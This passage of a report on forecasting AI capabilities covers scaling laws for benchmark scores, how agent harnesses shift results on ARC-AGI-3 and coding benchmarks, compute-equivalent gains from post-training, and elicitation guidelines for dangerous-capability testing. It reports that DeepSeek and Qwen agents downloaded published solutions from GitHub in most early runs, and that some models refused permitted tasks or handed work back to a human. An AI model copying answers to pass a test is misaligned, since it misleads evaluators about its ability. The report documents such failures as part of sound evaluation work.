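Jumps also look sharper when there are few models to compare. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a step. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled in the gaps with models that other people had already trained. They gathered scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama-2). Three underlying factors, which they interpret as general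 ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores. The first alone accounted for nearly 80%.

Their method has two equations. The first relates a model's score on a new task to its factors F:

score ≈ σ(w·F + b)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for every family. The second relates the factors to training compute C:

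F ≈ u·log C + v

where u and v differ from one family to another, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the first equation to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama-2, and used it to predict the scores of 30 models with more. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the scores followed a smooth curve. The scores of models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where the steep rise would come. Training compute was a much worse predictor of the scores than the factors were. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves accurately predicted the scores on these tasks of 20 models that they collected afterwards. The evidence on agent tasks, which take many steps, is thinner, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only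 GPT-4 on the other.

The first equation takes a model's benchmark scores as input, so it can predict the model's score on a hard test from its scores on easier ones only once the model exists. To forecast a model's scores before it is trained, a forecaster also needs the second equation and must assume that the developer will keep turning compute into ability at the same rate.

The method treats prompting techniques as fixed conditions and needs a separate curve for each one, so it has no curve for a technique that no one has tried yet. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve for plain prompts and one for *chain-of-thought* prompts, which contain worked examples that lead the model to reason step by step. They fitted a third for *self-consistency*, in which the model produces several chains of thought and the most common answer counts. The gain from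 chain-of-thought grew markedly with the model's ability, while the further gain from self-consistency grew much less.

Another approach is to include whatever enhancements developers use. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models with all kinds of post-training to estimate the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted this upper edge to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the edge stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

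The edge for difficult maths problems kept moving up. In a related estimate for 13-billion-parameter models, the attainable score on those problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures hold model size constant but not compute, so longer training probably accounts for part of the rise. The checks from one period to the next covered only compute levels that both periods shared, so they support using the edge for slightly newer models of familiar scale but provide little evidence about much larger ones.

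### How often the fits hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed the simple form y = a·exp(cx) + b. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, alternately rose and fell, were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. The sudden rises count as failures because a straight line through transformed data cannot fit them, but an S-shaped curve like that of Ruan and colleagues might. The 39% therefore measures how often one kind of formula fit one collection of tasks and models, not the chance that a given capability forecast will be right.

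They also found that seemingly harmless changes can alter or reverse a trend. Two of the comparisons below involve models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large text collections.

| What differed | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validation text: web pages or program code | HellaSwag (common sense) | C4 and RedPajama gave the same curve with web pages, but C4 looked better with code |
| Validation text: web pages or program code | CoQA (questions in conversation) | RedPajama looked better with web pages, and C4 with code |
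| Two research teams' models and test set-ups | CommonsenseQA | Scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean trend in the other |
| Range of losses among the models | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | The trend was visible over a wide range and disappeared over a narrow one |

On both HellaSwag and CoQA, C4 looked better when loss was measured on code than when it was measured on web pages. This is probably because a model that has seen little code will have a high loss on code, however good it is at everyday English. If the graph uses code loss to measure progress, that model seems to do surprisingly well on English tasks for its loss. The graph then reflects the contents of the training data more than how efficiently the model learned.

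For CommonsenseQA the cause is harder to find, because the two teams used different architectures, prompts, numbers of worked examples and question formats. One team also gave the models fewer answer options, which raises the score expected from guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho had to drop another task from their analysis because one version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

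Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the idea that task scores are inherently unreliable. They skip the loss and relate accuracy Q directly to training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

For example, if Q is 50% and α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the left-hand side and raises Q to about 71%. Another tenfold increase raises Q to 84%. On multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero.

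Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more. The average error over twelve benchmarks was two percentage points, though it was nearly six on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss that grow in the second step.

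This result is compatible with the 39%, because Krajewski and colleagues held many more conditions constant. All the runs behind these predictions used one data mixture, one training recipe and 20 tokens per parameter, and the fit excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. When they trained on C4 alone, the formula still worked for eight tasks, but the models did no better than chance on code and maths. Their forecasts also extrapolate by much less than OpenAI's factor of 1,000.

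*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of fitting a fixed formula, to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. The method is useful for tasks where performance plateaus or gets worse with scale, but it needs scores from earlier in the model's training.

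Better experiments may remove some of the irregularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the trouble with small models to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not recover a scaling law for the loss. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Errors in the loss scaling law carry over into any task forecast that starts from the loss.

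*Small-Scale Experiments* also relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their pre-training data is the same. This is consistent with the comparisons of C4 and RedPajama, where models trained on different data could have the same loss but different scores. But even if the finding holds generally, it is not enough to predict scores at a loss that no model has reached, because it only relates models with equal loss to each other.

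### What a prediction of a task score must state

A usable prediction has to give the conditions of the second step as well as those of the scaling law. An invented example might read:

> "A base model trained with 10^24 FLOP on our mixture of web pages and code, at 20 tokens per parameter, will score between 58% and 66% on benchmark Y. Each question has four options, the prompt contains five worked examples, and we count the option the model rates most probable as its answer. We chose Y before seeing any results. The fit uses 40 runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, all of which scored at least five percentage points above chance. We make no allowance for post-training, chain-of-thought prompts or tools."

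The last sentence is a *stated exclusion*, a factor that a claim openly leaves out. The sentence about choosing Y matters because a forecaster who tries 46 tasks and publishes only the 18 that fit will make the method look more reliable than it is. A forecaster who uses the loss as an intermediate step must also name the validation text. One who leaves out some of the benchmark's problems, as OpenAI did, should state how many and why, because the forecast then covers only the remaining problems.

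In a published forecast, the range (here 58% to 66%) is the easiest part to omit. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without calibrated prediction intervals. Readers cannot tell from an average error of two points over twelve benchmarks how far off the next prediction might be, especially for a model a hundred times larger than those used in the fit.

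## Tool access and the test harness

A forecast that assumes no tools is clear only if readers know which tools it excludes. Most people think of a code interpreter or web search, but the harness that connects a model to those tools also controls how much of its earlier work the model can access. On one recent benchmark, changing that part of the harness raised a model's score by more than 35 points without adding any tools.

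### What happens at each step

A language model keeps no record of a task between calls, so each input from the harness must contain everything the model needs for that step. All harnesses repeatedly call the model, carry out the action it requests and add the result to the history, but they differ in the details. If a harness can't read a reply, it may request another or count the step as a failure. A reasoning model outputs private reasoning before its visible reply, and some harnesses keep that reasoning in the history while others discard it. When the history outgrows the *context window*, the most text the model can take in at once, the harness shortens it or ends the attempt.

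Even harnesses for the same kind of work can differ widely. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, describe three that programmers use:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line only | Separate tools for reading, searching and editing files | Separate tools for reading, searching and editing files |
| Instructions and tool descriptions sent at every step | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 16,600 tokens |
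| History outgrows the context window | The attempt ends | The harness summarises the history | The harness summarises the history |

Dropping the oldest part of the history is called *truncation*, and replacing it with a summary is called *compaction*. A newer option lets the model choose what to summarise and when. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) reports that this option raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on a set of office tasks from 21% to 56% when the context was limited to about 32,000 tokens. The benefit was largest at tight limits like this one.

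### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. Humans can solve all of them, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Scores range from 0 to 100%. Players earn credit for each level they clear, based on how many actions they took compared with a human baseline, and later levels count for more.

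The foundation's Standard harness sends the model a text version of the screen and accepts one action per reply. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* adds that the harness re-prompts the model when a structured reply is invalid. The model has no code interpreter or web search. The history contains only what appeared on the screen and the model's visible replies, and the instructions invite the model to write down anything to carry forward.

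OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so at every move the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell that limit allows about 42 screens, but a game can run to hundreds.

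The researchers kept the private reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. They reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in both kinds of set-up. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the context-management features that a model's developer has designed for it. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during testing:

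| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

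The Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost than the Standard harness at every level of effort. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. On the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

The measured effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings with the Standard harness, but varied by only about three points with the Provider Adapter, where scores were already high enough to leave little room for improvement. A study that used only the Standard harness would have found a large effect and might have presented it as a fact about the model.

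In the Standard harness, low reasoning effort unexpectedly did worse than none, and ARC Prize does not explain why. A model with its private reasoning switched off may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

### What the model lost between moves

If Astra had no private reasoning at the "none" setting, the harness had none to discard, yet the scores still differed by 61.5 points. Retained reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the causes by changing the Standard harness into the Provider Adapter one step at a time. He used a Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the public games:

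| Old part of the history | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing truncation with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing the invitation to write notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and sending back the private reasoning more than reversed that drop. Notes, summaries and retained reasoning can partly substitute for one another, so the value of each depends on which of the others the harness already has.

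These percentages are very uncertain. Each of the 16 scores comes from one counted run, and Lencevicius chose games with a large known gap. On one game, two runs in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. A run of the same game was also replaced in the set-up with summaries but no invitation to take notes. Counting the original run instead would cut the share of the gap attributed to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. The evidence that summaries help is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much of the gap each factor explains.

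Lencevicius also built a more controlled test, in which a model sees a fact early and needs it much later to choose among ten options. In some episodes, the model could look the fact up again. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna always succeeded when the harness kept the full history. When the harness dropped old turns, Luna still succeeded in all 200 episodes that allowed a second lookup, because it looked the fact up. In the 200 episodes that did not, it chose correctly 15 times, slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all 200 episodes that allowed a second lookup and in none of the 200 that did not.

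A model can't be expected to know a fact that the harness has removed, so the failures are unsurprising. The useful result is that truncation did not reduce success when the model could recover the information. A programming agent that loses its view of a file can open the file again, but a model that worked out a rule of a game 100 moves ago may have nowhere to look it up.

Truncating the history also made GPT-6 Luna 2.9 to 4.0 times as expensive to run, even though it used 10% to 16% fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for input that repeats the beginning of the previous call, and dropping the oldest turns changes that beginning. The same effect may account for part of Astra's higher cost in the Standard harness.

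### A common harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. If developers could each bring their own software, a score might reflect the engineers' work more than the model's ability. In an extreme example from testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to the technology news site The Decoder. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes.

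OpenAI argues that nobody uses its models this way. ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction, and OpenAI trains its models to work under those conditions. Customers can't learn what to expect from either product from a test that switches these features off. The features are also general, and OpenAI did not build them for these games, so the objection to the Duke harness does not apply to them.

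OpenAI had an interest in the result. In its July article, it recommends its own programming interface and asks people who compare models to rely on tests that use its preferred settings. The article appeared shortly after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with Sol's 38.3%. The comparison changes two conditions at once, because the leaderboard uses the semi-private games and the Standard harness, while Sol's score came from the public games and OpenAI's settings. Sources outside OpenAI also support the central finding. ARC Prize found a large effect with Astra, and Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, found one with a Google model.

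A common interface can also put some models at a disadvantage. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

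Tool access also affects comparisons with people. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers, planners and persistent notes for individual games. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The Provider Adapter adds no such tools. It arguably brings the test closer to the human one, since people keep their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Citations of that result should mention the adapter.

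The foundation now publishes both scores with separate labels. The Standard score is useful for comparing models under one interface, though that interface may suit some models better than others. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer can get from a well-configured product. It is also the better guide to Astra's ability, meaning the best score it can achieve, because anyone with access to the interface can turn these settings on. If ARC Prize had published only the 62.7%, readers might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was still beyond the model.

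### Two tests of Claude Code

In February 2026, METR used its time-horizon tasks to test whether a developer's own harness always brings out much more capability, as ARC-AGI-3 might suggest. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of action and result, and GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and picks the highest-rated. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

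Neither product did better. To judge the uncertainty, METR used a *bootstrap*, which recalculates the result many times on randomly resampled data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. METR suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens and quadrupled its budget to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

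The CORE-Bench team at Princeton University had reported a very different result two months earlier, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Its benchmark asks an agent to reproduce results from scientific papers, using the original code and data. The team had tested every model in a standard harness called CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then tried Claude Code, and the team checked his results:

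| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The choice of harness reversed the order of the two Opus models. A forecaster following the Opus series would have seen performance fall from one version to the next in CORE-Agent but rise steeply in Claude Code. The 78% later became 95% because the team changed the scoring, accepting eight correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected and removing one task that was impossible to reproduce.

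Both teams tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so the different results must come from the tasks or from the harnesses they compared it with. METR's two harnesses were general and had few instructions, and its preliminary measurements suggest that it compared each product with whichever harness suited the model better. CORE-Agent contained detailed instructions that had worked well for weaker models, and the Princeton team suspects that they held Opus 4.5 back. If so, part of the 36-point gain came from removing those instructions.

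The team also hypothesizes that Anthropic tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. That could explain the especially large gain of Opus 4.5, but Sonnet 4 belongs to an earlier series and still gained 14 points. METR suggests that the products showed no advantage on its tasks because their makers designed them for use with a person who checks in, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Neither team ran the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations.

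### How much the harness usually matters

Running the same model twice in the same harness also gives different results, so a difference between two harnesses means little without a repeat run to compare it with. Liu and Han made this comparison for seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

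On 445 other tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This agrees with METR's finding, and the repeat runs make it the strongest of these comparisons for programming. It also fits the result about recoverable facts, since the agent can reread a code repository.

Some combinations of model and harness were exceptions. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on reply length. When a reply was cut off, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and by less than two on the larger set.

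Very large gaps often come from a poor fit of this kind. Liu and Han cite a result from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harness differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B they differed by 39.2 points, partly because the model had trouble using the tools in some harnesses. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the best and worst of seven scores would differ by chance even if the harnesses were equally good. The smaller gaps therefore probably overstate the effect of the harness.

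Some comparisons change the tools along with the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a 28-point gap between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on questions that require web research and file reading. Another study had found a similar gap, 30 points, between low and high elicitation effort on SWE-bench Verified. In Starace's comparison, however, the lowest-scoring harness gave the model a web browser, while the other two gave it a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points cannot be attributed entirely to how the harnesses organise the work. The figure also excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the provider's interface. Counting those as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points.

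Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the harness. Yao and colleagues found smaller differences between harnesses for models with higher average scores. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 in Codex and 10 in Qwen Code, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol completed 30 and 25. On the harder questions in Starace's study, however, the most capable Anthropic model had the largest gap of the five models tested. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are another reason not to assume that sensitivity to the harness will disappear as models improve.

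The scoring rule can also hide differences between harness settings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks in three harness settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score of three attempts varied by at most 0.035 between settings, while the average of three varied by up to 0.055. Occasional harness failures lower the score less when only the best attempt counts. The models ranked in the same order in every setting.

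Even a modest harness effect can matter in a close comparison. On the drug-research tasks in *TxBench-PP* (2026), a small three-tool harness called Pi beat Claude Code by 4.4 points on the same Claude models. Moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 within Pi raised the score by 4.6 points, so a buyer who switched from Pi to Claude Code at the same time could have lost nearly all of that gain.

### What "with tools" and "without tools" have to specify

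Astra had neither a code interpreter nor web search in either of its official ARC-AGI-3 tests. Its scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were therefore both achieved "without tools", but that phrase omits the condition that differed between the tests. For any task with many steps, a "without tools" claim also needs to specify how much of its earlier work the model could access, including whether the harness kept the model's private reasoning, whether the model could take notes, and what happened when the context was full.

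A claim about performance "with tools" needs all of this and a list of the specific tools, not just their types. The search tool in Starace's study used each provider's own search service where one was available, so "with web search" meant different services for different models. The claim also needs a description of internet access, including any blocked sites. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could go online, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published solution from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access; otherwise, they would have reported copying as programming ability.

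A capability claim should name the harness, its version and any settings the testers changed. Popular coding harnesses release more than two updates a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. The claim should also state the limits on steps and reply length, which mattered for OpenCode, and whether anyone improved the harness using the test tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* includes a harness improved this way and warns that its gains can't be fairly compared with the others. If the claim compares the model with people, readers need to know which tools and notes the people had.

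The most useful addition to a claim about progress between two models is a test of both in the same harness. In the Standard harness, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was 54.9 points. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's Provider Adapter score against Sol's Standard score, which makes the rise look like 92.1 points. OpenAI's 38.3% score for Sol can't be used to correct this comparison because it comes from the public games.

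## Post-training and elicitation

Testing two models in the same harness doesn't show why one did better. The newer model may have had a larger training run, but its developer has probably changed the post-training too, and the testers may have found better prompts. Forecasters who measure progress in training compute need a way to express these other gains in the same unit.

### Compute-equivalent gain

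Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one. They call any technique that improves a model after its initial training a *post-training enhancement*. The term covers prompts and tools, which change nothing inside the model, as well as *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG) of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement:

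1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would score p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

The third step needs a curve of scores against training compute. If the score rises by m points with each tenfold increase in compute, then

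CEG = 10^((p* − p)/m)

In the invented example of Model X, the models in the series scored 40, 50 and 60, gaining ten points with each tenfold increase in training compute. A Python interpreter raised Model X's score from 60 to 85, so the interpreter's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10^2.5, or about 316. This figure assumes that the trend continues well beyond the data, because no model in the series scored above 60 without tools.

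Davidson and colleagues reviewed a real case involving a *verifier*, a model that rates candidate solutions to maths problems. Training it on human judgements of every reasoning step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. About 200 times more pre-training compute had raised the score by 20 points, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had raised the score by only 10 points, the CEG for the same 8-point improvement would have been 69.

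Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and for most estimates they did not fit a curve. They searched published results for a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the CEG. They sorted the enhancements into five types:

| Type | Example | CEG | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
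|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 for facts, maths and dates; no gain in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times higher |
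| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Data | Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard maths; about 5 on easier benchmarks | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though Minerva is an exception. The compute figures exclude human labour. The AI Security Institute estimates that the gains from elicitation are equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute, but 20 is not a ceiling, because most of Davidson and colleagues' figures are lower bounds.

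### Why one technique has many CEGs

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is specific to a combination of technique, task and model series. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and ratings, had a CEG of over 3,900 for following instructions and over 130 on a few language benchmarks, but showed no gain on many others. The highest figure comes from human ratings, which InstructGPT was trained to optimise.

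The choice of comparison models matters just as much. The estimate of 9 for chain-of-thought prompts comes from Google's PaLM models. The largest was trained on too little data for its size, so it was weaker than its training compute should have made it and easier for a smaller model to overtake. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic models that were probably better trained, seven of eight benchmarks gave values between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave a meaningless 0.05. These benchmarks also included less maths, where chain-of-thought helps most, so PaLM's training explains only part of the difference.

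If extra training compute barely improves a score, even a small improvement from another source will have a very large CEG. The measure cannot be applied to tasks that no model can do without the enhancement, such as operating laboratory equipment. Published results may also inflate the estimates, because researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their technique looks good.

Multiplying the CEGs of two enhancements can overstate their combined effect. Suppose each enhancement adds ten points on a curve that rises ten points per tenfold increase in compute, so each has a CEG of 10. Their combined CEG is 100 if they correct the model's answers to different questions, because together they add 20 points, but it is still 10 if they correct the same answers.

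Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, but few papers report results for enhancements both separately and together. For Minerva, they estimated that adding a majority vote over many answers to the fine-tuning raised the CEG only from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, but from 1,700 to 1.2 million on a harder maths benchmark. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high and doubt that a straight line describes the scaling. AlphaCode's developers added six enhancements to the programming system one after another. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, although three of the steps lowered it.

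### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much post-training and elicitation had improved GPT-4. It had access to the base model and to two later versions that OpenAI had post-trained. The 195 test tasks included programming, repairing servers, finding information online and making rough numerical estimates.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model in a simple harness | 5% (± 2) |
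| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, June 2023 version, in the same harness | 30% (± 6) |
| The June 2023 version with METR's best enhancements | 38% (± 6) |

METR's enhancements included better prompts and tools for browsing and editing files. At each step, the agent also generated eight possible actions, and a second model chose among them. METR had fine-tuned this second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

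OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best agent. METR's own additions raised it by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. With the same model, two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple harness, so extra software can also lower a score.

METR gave several reasons why these gains might be too high. It had chosen tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents, and it included some groups of tasks only after a related model had succeeded on at least one. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Better prompts might have raised the 5% and reduced the apparent effect of post-training.

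Other choices may have led METR to underestimate the gains. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, which might be easier to improve because OpenAI may have done less to develop them. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, without access to the model's weights (its trained parameters). It also left many obvious techniques untried, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations.

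The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it predates models trained to reason at length. It remains a rare case in which outsiders could test the same model before and after its developer's post-training.

### Which failures count

A tester who improves an agent needs a rule for when to stop and what to do about the remaining failures. METR's guidelines call for fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, giving it the best available harness, and improving the system on a set of development tasks. The evaluators then run separate test tasks and treat each failure according to its cause:

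| Cause of failure | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds or leaves the rest of the job to a human; a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix the problem and repeat the task, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or cannot use earlier information | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but let failures on the test tasks stand |
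| Trade-off: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may harm others | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

A model's failure is spurious only if an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it. The errors should also recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of its tasks probably needs only a little extra training, but one that misjudges difficulty in both directions may have a real weakness.

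Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's ability. If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks and refuses another ten, counting the refusals as successes gives a score of 60%, but the model might have failed some of those ten if it had tried. Repeating the tasks gives better evidence. METR described its categories as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

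The guidelines also suggest a *safety margin*, acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level, because the developer may improve the model before the next evaluation and outsiders may find better techniques, especially if they steal the weights. If a policy treats 50% on some test as dangerous and evaluators expect later enhancements to add 8 points, they should require safeguards at 42%. Such estimates can be uncertain. The 8-point gain between METR's last two scores could be anything from about zero to 16 points if the errors in those scores are independent.

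Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar buffer and cite Anthropic's 2023 safety policy as an example. That policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. This makes the test more sensitive, but the size of the buffer still depends on a forecast of future enhancements.

### Experiments that separate searching from testing

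The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol to make elicitation experiments easier to reproduce and compare. Under the protocol, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test data out of development. They record both the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. The institute describes the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

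How much elicitation is enough depends on which attackers the test is meant to represent. A skilled group with plenty of computing power can try methods that a lone amateur cannot, so the institute relates its elicitation experiments to the expertise and resources of particular attackers. It also considers these experiments useful for forecasting, since capabilities that take special effort to elicit today may indicate what later models will be able to do.

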